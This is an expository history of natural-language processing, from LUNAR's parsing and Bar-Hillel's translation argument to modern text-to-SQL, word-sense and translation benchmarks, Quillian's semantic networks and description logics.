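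Johnson reports the result as about 90%, which counts the clerical failures as successes. Even the 78% figure slightly overstates the program's ability, because it leaves out requests for information that the database did not hold, and comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The geologists also knew what such a database was likely to contain. A psychology student who tried LUNAR needed five attempts to find a question it could answer. One failed attempt was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar did not cover "all your", the table held no weights, and the program had no concept of ownership. Woods wanted readers to take the statistics "with several grains of salt", and LUNAR never went into regular use.

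### Why a parse was enough

LUNAR could answer the geologists' questions because Woods could fix the meaning of each word in advance. "High-alkali rocks", "volcanics" and "fine-grained igneous" all led to the same code in the table. "Contain" always meant that a laboratory had found a substance in a sample. In general English, the word has different senses when a box contains a pen, a letter contains a threat or a government contains an epidemic. None of these was in the database, so LUNAR did not have to distinguish them.

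The parse is purely level one. The rules go slightly further by checking whether a word names a sample or an element, but this requires only short lists of names. LUNAR had no information about what plagioclase is or why anyone would measure it. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Woods compared such a program to a person blind from birth discussing colours, and wrote that it would "always be talking about things which it does not know anything about".

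LUNAR could calculate an average that was not in the table, but it could not reason from general facts. To answer "Does every sample contain silicon?", it checked each sample. If a geologist typed "All samples contain silicon", LUNAR checked whether the statement was true and discarded it. A program such as Ostapov's LEIBNIZ instead stores statements and matches later questions against them.

### Where to attach a phrase

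In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements" (breccias are rocks made of broken fragments), "for all major elements" could grammatically belong to "give", "analysis" or "breccias". Only "analysis" makes sense, since geologists analyse a rock for an element. The version of LUNAR at the conference attached such a phrase to the nearest word that could take its preposition. If a rule then failed to find a phrase it needed, it searched further down the parse tree. Woods calls this patching the system up rather than solving the problem, but it usually worked because LUNAR's questions covered so few kinds of thing.

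General English offers many more possibilities. "I saw the man with a telescope" has two parses. In the longer version, "I saw the man in the park with a telescope", the choices for the second phrase depend on the first:

- If "in the park" describes the man, "with a telescope" can attach to "saw", "man" or "park".
- If "in the park" says where the seeing happened, "with a telescope" can attach to "saw" or "park". Most speakers no longer allow "man", because the two attachments would cross.

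This makes five parses, or six for speakers who allow crossing. Without crossing, the counts follow the Catalan numbers. A third phrase raises the number of parses to 14, a fourth to 42 and a fifth to 132, and ten phrases allow 58,786.

Woods also built a more general method into the parser. It collects every place where the new phrase could attach, then checks stored information about which combinations are likely. Given the information that people can see with optical instruments, it chooses "saw with a telescope" and "the man in the park". This guess is sensible, but the method would make it even if the previous sentence had been about a man who had just bought a telescope.

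In the 1990s, researchers began replacing such hand-written preferences with statistics from sentences that linguists had parsed. The standard collection, the Penn Treebank, includes tens of thousands of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. A statistical parser learns from them, for example, that a phrase beginning with "of" nearly always attaches to the noun before it. It then chooses the most probable parse of the whole sentence. The usual score combines the share of correct phrases that a parser finds with the share of its proposed phrases that are correct. Michael Collins's 1997 parser scored about 88% on newspaper text, and by 2020 parsers based on neural language models scored about 96%. A long sentence may have twenty or more phrases, so even a parser that scores 96% makes mistakes in many long sentences.

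Attachment was among the harder decisions. In 1994 Adwait Ratnaparkhi and colleagues showed trained annotators only the four words that matter most, such as "saw", "man", "with" and "telescope". The annotators chose the same attachment as the treebank 88% of the time, and 93% when they could read the whole sentence. A year later a program by Collins and James Brooks reached 84.5% from the four words. Grammar and word statistics had come close to people's accuracy with the same four words. Some of the remaining cases presumably depend on facts outside the sentence.

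### From questions to SQL

Most databases now use a common query language, SQL. With invented names for the table and its columns, the question about plagioclase might become:

```sql
SELECT AVG(concentration) FROM analyses
WHERE constituent = 'PLAG' AND sample IN
  (SELECT sample FROM analyses WHERE constituent = 'RB');
```

A language model can write this query from the question and a description of the table, without a separate parser or hand-written rules. But the task has become harder in one respect, because developers now want systems that work with databases they weren't built for, whereas Woods wrote a dictionary for a single database. The model has to infer that a column called "constituent" holds minerals and that "PLAG" means plagioclase.

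The main benchmark for translating questions into SQL is BIRD. According to its project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, it has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases, in fields from hockey to healthcare, and keeps much of the untidy formatting of real data. Some questions come with a hint, for example that a loan requires the account holder to be the owner. Testers score an answer by comparing the results of the model's query with those of the official query. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

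GPT-4 scored 55% in 2023. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 73% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 71%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late August the best result on the leaderboard was 82%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could reach the mid-80s at a high cost per question. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a cheaper model past human-level accuracy by rewarding it for correct queries on training examples that experts had checked.

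The checking mattered because many of BIRD's official answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts review 498 BIRD questions with the help of an AI agent, and found errors or ambiguities in 52.8%. They also found them in 62.8% of 121 questions from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses the "K-12" column, which also counts kindergarten. In a Spider 2.0-Snow question about weather near a given point, the official query swaps latitude and longitude.

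Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with the ranking on the originals.

These errors also make the human score hard to interpret. BIRD's hint for the question about schools is to use "K-12", so a careful engineer who follows it will write the same wrong query and get full marks. BIRD therefore partly measures how closely a person or a model follows the annotators' habits.

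Comparing results can also mislead when the official query is right. For "a list of customers", a query could reasonably return names, identification numbers or both, but Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that most tests accept only one version. Conversely, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) show in *ParSEval* that a wrong query can pass if the test database contains no duplicates or missing values that would expose it.

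Real systems still make many mistakes. Lian, Li and colleagues at Baidu found in *CoeusBI* that accuracy fell when a query had to combine several tables, and that tables with very many columns made it harder to pick the right columns. Systems can also use the wrong SQL dialect. In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that had to find the ten best-paid employees in an Oracle database and ended its query with "LIMIT 10", which works in MySQL but not in Oracle.

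A query that runs and returns a believable number for a slightly different question is more dangerous than the Oracle mistake, which at least produces an error message. LUNAR was less prone to this because it usually rejected a question it could not parse or interpret, and it could sometimes name the phrase that caused the trouble. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) try to give language models a similar ability to decline to answer. One method translates the finished query back into English and compares it with the original question. Another runs the query on small invented tables to check that it behaves as the question requires. The methods caught 64% of a leading system's errors, so the system could withhold those answers. When Alrashed and colleagues used the methods to check three benchmarks,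 including BIRD, more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were faults in the official answers.

A model cannot answer some questions correctly without knowing more about what the user wants. *BIRD-INTERACT* tests how models handle this with 600 tasks that include ambiguous requests and follow-up questions, and it lets the model ask a simulated user what they meant.

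## A sentence that grammar cannot translate: the box in the pen

Woods had fixed one sense of "contain" in advance, so LUNAR never had to choose between its senses. A program that translates ordinary text has to make such choices all the time. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that no computer could make some of these choices, and gave as an example a sentence that English speakers understand at once.

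In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. French has *stylo* for the writing tool and *parc* for the playpen, so a translator into French has to choose. Parsing doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in the same position either way. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly, except through an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. Garvin's codes for the 1954 demonstration included rules of roughly this kind.

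One possible remedy was to let the program look at more of the text. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the early research, had suggested examining N words on either side of the ambiguous one. He argued that a large enough N would make the meaning clear, since someone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it was true of computers too. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't mention this, so a computer could store every word of it, or of a whole book, and still lack the fact it needs.

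Bar-Hillel gave another example to show that related words nearby are an unreliable guide to a word's meaning. A program that took "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared close to it would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains exactly the same words.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they suggested giving the computer the missing knowledge. He answered that the computer would need a "universal encyclopedia", and called the idea "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously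 proposed a way to make it draw them when a person would.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he concluded that as long as they sometimes occur, a translation service that promises human quality needs a person to correct the output. He wanted researchers to plan for this "post-editor" instead of waiting for full automation. He also warned them not to be misled by early progress. A program that cuts the possible translations of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 might seem nearly finished, but four words could still have three translations each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), and he expected the remaining work to take many times the effort already spent.

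### What survived of the argument

Bar-Hillel was right that the choice can depend on knowledge the text doesn't state. A program could get Little John's sentence right without knowing anything about sizes, since "toy" suggests children and children suggest playpens. But this shortcut fails for the inkstand in the pen.

So far he has also been right that nobody can write all this knowledge down by hand, although the builders of Cyc have been trying since 1984. The eight chairs are a weak argument for this, however, because a program can produce every fact in the example from one stored number and a rule for comparing numbers. The harder problem, which he mentioned afterwards, is getting the program to draw the inference that matters. It has to work out that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen, without wasting time on irrelevant inferences, such as that the box is smaller than Paris.

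Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to supply machines with this knowledge, but a language model picks up much of it by learning to predict words. Stories about toddlers climbing out of playpens and clerks putting pens in their pockets contain information about size, even if no sentence states it. Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program was wrong, but his forecast for "the foreseeable future" held up for decades because nobody in 1960 had the digital text or the computing power to try this.

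The sentence about Little John's box is no longer a good test of this. Linguists have quoted it for more than sixty years, so a language model's training data probably includes the answer along with the question. Thousands of less famous examples provide better evidence.

### From dictionary definitions to language models

In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed a method of word-sense disambiguation that needed only an ordinary dictionary. The program compares the definitions of neighbouring words and chooses the senses whose definitions share the most words. In Lesk's example, "pine cone", one definition of each word mentions evergreen trees, so the program chooses the tree and its fruit over the verb "pine" and the geometric shape. The method would probably work for Little John, because definitions of "toy" and "playpen" are both likely to mention children and playing. It would fail for the inkstand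 in the pen, because definitions of "inkstand" and the writing tool are both likely to mention ink. Lesk's method ignores how the words are arranged, as did the thesaurus methods that Bar-Hillel criticized.

Later researchers trained programs on text in which people had marked the sense of each word. The standard collection, SemCor, has 226,036 marked words, with senses taken from WordNet. A program trained on it learns which contexts go with which sense, but has few examples of rare senses. Newer classifiers therefore also use the definitions of the senses. BEM, from 2020, has one neural network that converts a word in its sentence into a list of numbers, and another that does the same for each definition. It chooses the definition whose numbers match best. Both networks start out as language models, so they already contain some of what BEM needs before it is trained on marked words.

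A general-purpose language model needs no special training to choose among a word's senses. A tester gives it a passage with one word marked and a numbered list of senses, and the model replies with a number.

### Choosing from a list of senses

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 language models in this way on 4,861 words. The main prompt included the sentence with the marked word, the five sentences before it and the one after it. For "fields" in a description of an old English church, the list had 17 senses, including enclosed farmland, an open plain and a battlefield. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 95.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, but the differences among the three were too small to be statistically reliable.

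These scores depend heavily on corrections to the answer key. Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged the 363 items on which at least six disagreed with the existing answer. Three lexicographers then judged each item independently, without seeing the old answer, and any sense chosen by at least two became the official answer. This changed 211 answers. The researchers dropped another 56 items because at least two lexicographers found no suitable answer or all three chose different senses.

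One correction concerned the word "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". The old key listed its meaning as the activity of investigating, but the next sentence refers to "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the sense "written document". The table shows how the same answers score under each version of the key.

| System | Original key (%) | After corrections in 2022 (%) | After corrections in 2026 (%) | 2026 key, similar senses merged (%) |
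|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| ConSeC (classifier, 2021) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 93.9 |
| BEM (classifier, 2020) | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 91.0 |
| Always the commonest sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 76.6 |

The latest corrections turned 190 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers into right ones and five right answers into wrong ones. GPT-5.5 had helped choose which items to review, which could explain the difference. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained almost as much (3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5). A shared bias is still possible, since language models learn from similar text and the lexicographers did not check a random sample of the answers that GPT-5.5 accepted.

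Bad labels had lowered the older classifiers' scores too. When Philippov and colleagues used a language model to relabel SemCor and then retrained the same classifiers on it, the scores rose by several points.

The lexicographers often disagreed about the hard items. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.537, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of WordNet's distinctions are very fine, such as the one between "however" meaning "despite anything to the contrary" and "however" meaning "by contrast". When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, the best models reached 98.7%, and public groupings made by other researchers also raised scores on the hard items. The 98.7% is more relevant to Bar-Hillel's example than the 95.6%, because a playpen and a writing pen are very different things.

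Two further experiments help show how the models choose a sense. WordNet lists common senses first, and always choosing the first one scores 61.6%. With the senses in random order, that strategy scored only 25.2%, but five leading models lost just 0.23 points on average, so they were not relying on a sense's position in the list. The other experiment measured something close to Weaver's N by giving two Gemma 4 models either the sentence alone or the sentence with the six around it. The longer passage raised their accuracy by only 0.91 and 0.78 points. Words like "study" do need the wider context, but for most words in the test, what the model had already learned mattered much more than additional context.

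Philippov and colleagues point out that all these scores are upper limits, because someone has already found the ambiguous word and listed its meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a list helps by asking six older open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Adding the list raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% for broad distinctions, and from 67.7% to 71.9% for fine ones. Without it, the models often drew distinctions that the annotators had not intended. One model classified "club" as having different meanings for a social club and a decision-making body, while the annotators counted both as organized groups.

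Models do worse when they have to produce the meanings themselves. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, asked 16 models for five meanings of each of 100 words in nine languages. Between 20% and 41% of the meanings were wrong, depending on the model, and about 70% of the wrong meanings given for foreign words were listed in English dictionaries. For the French *cravate*, which means a necktie, one model wrote that trees were tied together with *cravates*. It had apparently carried over another meaning of the English "tie", a kind of mistake that would also make a translation wrong. The error rates are probably inflated, because a model has to give five meanings even if the word has only two.

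### When the sense has to show in the translation

A translator has to know the right word in the other language without being given a list of meanings. DiBiMT, a test from 2022, checks this with English sentences that contain an ambiguous word. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) used it to compare programs translating into Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. In one example, the commercial translator DeepL mistranslated "blaze", which can mean a fire or a white mark on a horse's face, while BLOOMZ, an early open language model, translated it correctly.

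A translator has to choose between a word's senses only when the other language uses different words for them, so we can't calculate the expected number of translation errors from a score of 95.6% for picking senses.

Recent tests suggest that programs still fall well short when the vocabulary is specialized or the missing information is outside the text. SportsEval, from 2025, has 300 English passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf, with 971 uses of sports terms to translate into Icelandic. Sport gives everyday words special meanings. A driver in golf is a club, and a file in chess is a column of squares. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test's designers found current programs had considerable difficulty. Some of this difficulty may not come from ambiguity, since a program can correctly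 identify a driver as a golf club and still lack the Icelandic term for it.

Qwen3.5-27B fully succeeded less than half the time on Pan, Wang and Biemann's captions, where the clue is in the picture. Qwen3.7-Plus, a newer model from the same family, scored 92.7% on Philippov's test. The models and the scoring differ, so having to produce a translation can explain only part of this gap.

### Machine translation and professional translators

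Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation programs on new texts. In 2025 people rated the output for 16 language pairs, using news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts chosen for their difficulty. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. People also rated professional translations for 15 of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and matched or beat the human translation in ten of those. The professionals were in the top group for six of their 15 pairs.

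| Language pair | Professional translation | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
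| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

These results don't show that programs now translate better than a careful professional. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations had not gone through the checks that a published book or sworn document would get, and that raters may have preferred a different style. For English to Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents. The official raters had marked 19.2% of the words in the human translation as errors, but the researcher marked only 7.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better, at 5.8%, but the human translation had slightly more passages that the researcher considered exceptionally idiomatic.

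Many programs failed in basic ways in some languages. Many wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, when asked for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic scoring for Egyptian Arabic, but raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. When asked for Maasai, programs often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. The Maasai scores can't be used to compare programs with people, though, because the professional translation scored below 10, which suggests a problem with the translations, the ratings or both, and the four raters agreed poorly with one another.

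Scores also depended on the kind of text, and speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. For English to Estonian, the best program scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The fiction score is less impressive than it looks, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and raters who mark errors may not notice when a translation loses the author's voice.

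Separate tests in the same year found more specific weaknesses. Even the best programs sometimes kept English word order in Russian or translated set phrases too literally. Russian and Serbian grammar often reveals the gender of someone writing in the first person, and most programs translated first-person product reviews as if a man had written them. Some programs were balanced overall, but only because they favoured men for some products and women for others.

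For 2026, raters compared translations of the same passage side by side. WMT (2026) also warned that any reference translations would be machine output edited by people or selected by a program, so they are not a good measure of what professionals produce unaided.

Other language models have scored newer models on the 2026 texts. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's translation team reports 89.5 out of 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, against 66.5 for Microsoft Translator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges, and it lost first place when a different judge was used. The judges also disagreed about translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 with one method and 71.8 with the other. Human ratings vary too. When ten annotators with English degrees scored the same 651 translations, their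 scores for a single translation typically differed from the average by about 16 points.

A translation model can have a high average score and still make frequent mistakes. Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2, scored around 90 on standard test sentences in 33 languages. But when the team analysed 5,000 of its translations of real-world text, 56% had at least one problem with accuracy, and 21% omitted or added something. The new model reduced the share of translations with mistranslations by 43%, but post-editors still have many errors to correct.

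Some evidence suggests that Bar-Hillel's combination of machine and post-editor works best. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim used a language model to rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations edited by people came first or second in every language pair that included them. Their average rank was 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. The editing may have made the translations better, or the model may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output tends to do. Kim and colleagues note that only human ratings can settle this.

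## Meaning as a network of linked concepts: Quillian's semantic memory

Bar-Hillel had left open how a computer could draw the right inference from stored knowledge when it needed to. M. Ross Quillian worked on this problem through the 1960s, first as a graduate student. Quillian (1962) pointed out that the word "murder" does not contain the word "death", although any English speaker knows that death is part of the idea of murder. He expected fully automatic, high-quality translation to depend on representing meanings in a form that shows such overlaps.

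### Searching outward from two words

*Semantic Memory* (Quillian, 1966), better known from a shortened 1968 version, describes a program that compares two words and reports what connects them. Quillian took definitions from an ordinary dictionary and rewrote them by hand as a network. Each sense of a word has exactly one type node, which leads to a cluster of token nodes that spell out the definition. Each token node points to the type node of the word it stands for. For example, the definition of "plant" includes a token node for "food", which the program can follow to the definition of "food".

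Given "cry" and "comfort", the program works outward from each in turn. It tags each node it reaches with the starting word and the node it came from. If it finds a tag from the other word, the two searches have met, and it can follow the tags back to recover both paths. Here they met at "sad". The program printed "CRY2 IS AMONG OTHER THINGS TO MAKE A SAD SOUND", and added that to comfort can be to make something less sad. The "2" marks a particular sense of "cry", so the search had also chosen between senses.

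Quillian's program found two paths between "plant" and "live". The shorter one came straight from the definition of a plant as a live structure. The longer one went through "food", because a plant gets food from the air and a being has to take in food to stay alive. Quillian called the longer path an inference because neither definition contained the whole connection.

The memory held definitions of at most twenty words at a time, and irrelevant connections would have been a problem in a larger one. Quillian estimated that each node in a full network would branch to at least three others, which gives more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes from a single word (3 + 3² + ... + 3¹⁰ = 88,572). Paths from most pairs of words would then meet somewhere, often without showing an interesting connection. Even in the small memory, paths from "plant" and "man" met at "animal", partly because the dictionary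 says that a plant is *not* an animal.

Quillian hoped that such searches would help with ambiguous words. In "After the strike, the president sent him away", readers think of a labour dispute, but if "umpire" replaces "president", they think of baseball. A search from either word could find the nearer sense of "strike". Such a search would not help with Bar-Hillel's inkstand in the pen, because it does not depend on how the words are arranged.

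### Reading "lawyer's client"

The program in Quillian (1969), in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*, does look at how words are arranged. Each concept in its memory begins with a link to a more general concept, its superset. After that come links to properties, which are pairs such as "colour: white" or "employ: professional". The entry for "client" has "person" as its superset and one property, that the client employs a professional. To read "lawyer's client", the program goes through these steps:

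1. It takes the property "employ: professional" and looks for a word in the phrase that could mean "employ". There isn't one.
2. It looks for a word that could mean "professional". A lawyer is a kind of professional, so "lawyer" is a candidate.
3. It runs a stored check on the grammar, called a form test. "Lawyer" ends in *'s* and comes immediately before "client", so the test succeeds.
4. It copies the property, puts the lawyer in place of the professional, and prints "UNDER DISCUSSION IS A CLIENT WHO EMPLOYS A LAWYER".

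The phrase doesn't mention employment. "The lawyer's accountant" has the same grammar, but there the lawyer is the employer. A level-one program parses both phrases the same way, so it can't determine who employs whom.

A richer version of the program added that the lawyer represents or advises the client, but it inferred too much from other phrases. Quillian planned to have a human teacher supply missing facts and form tests while the program read 20 children's books about firemen. He hoped it would need little help by the last one. By 1969 nobody had seriously begun this teaching, and the program handled only certain isolated phrases and sentences.

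### Does a canary have skin?

Superset links allow a program to store a fact once and apply it to everything below. A small network might look like this:

| Concept | Superset | Properties stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (none) | Has skin, eats, breathes |
| Bird | Animal | Has wings, can fly |
| Fish | Animal | Has fins, can swim |
| Canary | Bird | Is yellow, can sing |
| Penguin | Bird | Cannot fly |
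| Shark | Fish | Can bite |

To answer "Does a canary have skin?", the program looks at "canary" and finds nothing about skin. It follows the superset link to "bird", finds nothing there either, and continues to "animal", where it finds "has skin" and answers yes. Deriving a concept's properties from its supersets in this way is called inheritance.

To answer "What do a canary and a shark have in common?", the program looks for a concept that can be reached from both. The search from "canary" tags "bird" and then "animal". The search from "shark" tags "fish", then reaches "animal" and finds the tag left by the first search. Both are animals, so both have skin, eat and breathe. The program also has to keep track of which kinds of link it has followed. If the network included "lemon", the searches from "canary" and "lemon" would meet at the property "yellow", but neither is a kind of the other.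 Quillian's 1969 program therefore used tags that distinguish a path made only of superset links from one that passes through a property.

### Do people store knowledge this way?

The psychologist Allan Collins thought that human memory might have the same structure. If it does, people should need more time for questions that require more steps. In 1969 Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences and timed how quickly they pressed a "true" or "false" button. "A canary can sing" took about 1.31 seconds, "A canary can fly" 1.38 and "A canary has skin" 1.47. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, each extra level added about 75 milliseconds, for categories as well as properties. The model made no prediction about false sentences, because people can reject a sentence such as "A shark plays basketball" in too many ways.

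Others soon found that distance in the network was a poor explanation. Carol Conrad reported in 1972 that the sentences also differed in how readily people think of the property. Few people asked to describe a canary mention its skin. Once Conrad accounted for this, most of the effect of distance on the property sentences disappeared.

Typicality was harder still to reconcile with the model. "Robin" and "penguin" are both one link below "bird", but people confirm that a robin is a bird more quickly. They also confirm "A dog is an animal" faster than "A dog is a mammal", although "mammal" should lie between "dog" and "animal" in the hierarchy. Edward Smith and colleagues proposed in 1974 that people compare features rather than climb a hierarchy. A robin shares more features with a typical bird than a penguin does.

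Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised the theory in 1975. They gave up the strict hierarchy, let links differ in strength, and allowed people to store the same fact in several places. Activation spreads from a concept to its neighbours and fades with time and distance, so a strong link between "robin" and "bird" explains the quick answer. Spreading activation also explains why people recognize "nurse" as a word faster just after seeing "doctor", typically in about 550 milliseconds instead of 600. But the revised theory is harder to test, since almost any fast answer can be explained by a strong link.

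In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic tried to avoid the problem of familiarity by teaching people invented categories. Contrary to Collins and Quillian's prediction, answers did not slow down with distance in the hierarchy in three of the four experiments. The slowing appeared only when people had learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can reason through a stored hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever possible. Still, people seem to use inheritance for things they know nothing about. Someone told that a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet will assume that it has four legs and breathes, and can't have inferred this from the features of muffelets.

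A program can still use inheritance to answer correctly, following links up the network to more general concepts, even if people usually find the answer another way.

### What does a link mean?

Woods, who designed LUNAR, raised a more serious objection for programmers. In *What's in a Link* (1975), he argued that people drew networks without deciding what their links meant. Suppose a node has one link to "telephone", labelled as its superset, and another to "black", labelled as a modifier. This could define the concept of a black telephone, or it could mean that telephones are black, without making clear whether that applies to all telephones or only some.

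The same problem affects facts about individuals. A link labelled HEIGHT might lead from John to the value "6 feet", but for "John's height is greater than 6 feet", it has to lead to a condition. A link labelled HIT from John to Mary looks like the HEIGHT link but records something John did, so the two need different treatment. A person reading the diagram makes these distinctions without noticing, but a program needs explicit rules for them.

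Relative clauses show how a network can lose the meaning of a whole sentence. Some networks stored "The dog that bit the man had rabies" as two facts, that the dog bit the man and that it had rabies, joined at a single node for the dog. "The dog that had rabies bit the man" produced the same network. Quillian had once suggested to Woods that part of a sentence works as stage directions. "That bit the man" would then be an instruction for finding the right dog, which the program could discard after use. Woods objected that a reader may never have heard of the dog. In that case the program has to create a node for it and keep the description that identifies the dog separate from the new information about it. Links therefore had to serve as definitions, facts and search instructions, and the notation did not distinguish these uses.

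Woods suggested giving each node a special link to a description of what it stands for. For "John sold Mary a book", he favoured a separate node for the sale, with links to John as agent, Mary as recipient and the book as patient. These thematic roles avoid the need to fit three participants into a link with only two ends.

A network can also require more detail than a sentence provides. A 1963 program by Robert Lindsay stored families as parents and their children, so it had no good way to record "Harry is John's uncle" without placing Harry as a brother of either John's father or John's mother. Woods concluded that a network needs to store "uncle" directly as well. A translator into French can use *oncle*, which is equally vague, but a translator into Swedish has to find out whether Harry is a *farbror* (father's brother) or a *morbror* (mother's brother).

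In *Meaning and Links*, Woods later extended the argument to database tables, records and classes in object-oriented programming. Changing the notation does not by itself specify what the connections mean.

### Penguins, Quakers and description logics

To handle penguins, the program stores "cannot fly" with "penguin" and stops at the first relevant property it finds, so it never reaches "can fly" at "bird". This changes the meaning of the link at "bird" from "every bird can fly" to "a bird can fly unless a property stored closer to the starting concept contradicts this". A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and will have to withdraw the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin.

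The nearest answer also depends on how the programmer drew the network. Suppose it contains the link from Tweety to "penguin", and the programmer adds one from Tweety directly to "bird". The new link is true and adds no information, but "can fly" is now as near as "cannot fly". In the 1980s David Touretzky proposed giving priority to the more specific concept instead of the nearer one. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "cannot fly" takes priority over "can fly" however many links there are.

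This rule fails if neither concept includes the other. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the network supports both the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist and the conclusion that he was not. A program can draw no conclusion or choose one of the two, but nothing in the network justifies choosing one over the other.

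Description logics avoid these problems by giving each link a fixed mathematical meaning. They grew out of KL-ONE, a system that Ronald Brachman began developing in the 1970s. A concept stands for a set of things, and a superset link means that every member of one set belongs to the other. The two readings of Woods's telephone now look different:

- **Definition:** BlackTelephone ≡ Telephone ⊓ Black. A black telephone is anything that is both a telephone and black.
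- **General claim:** Telephone ⊑ Black. Every telephone is black.

A fact about one particular telephone has a third form, Black(phone1).

In a description logic, a statement about "every" member of a class allows no exceptions. If the program has the statements "every bird can fly", "every penguin is a bird" and "no penguin can fly", it will correctly deduce that there are no penguins. Ordinary description logics have no way to say "normally", so the author must list the exceptions or leave out the claim about birds. Making the language more expressive can also slow the program down. Brachman and Hector Levesque showed in 1984 that adding one seemingly minor construction to a small language of this kind could make it far harder to check whether one concept includes another. Designers of very large networks, such as those for medical terms, often accept a less expressive language so that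 the program can finish its checks.

### Networks built for translation

Others had put such networks on computers before Quillian. Sowa (1987) notes in *Semantic Networks* that early implementations served both artificial intelligence and machine translation. Richens, who had tried word-by-word translation with punched cards, designed a semantic network in 1956 as an interlingua at the Cambridge Language Research Unit. Margaret Masterman, who led the unit, developed a set of about 100 basic concepts, such as FOLK, STUFF and DO, which her group used to define some 15,000 dictionary entries. In her system, a concept could have more than one superset.

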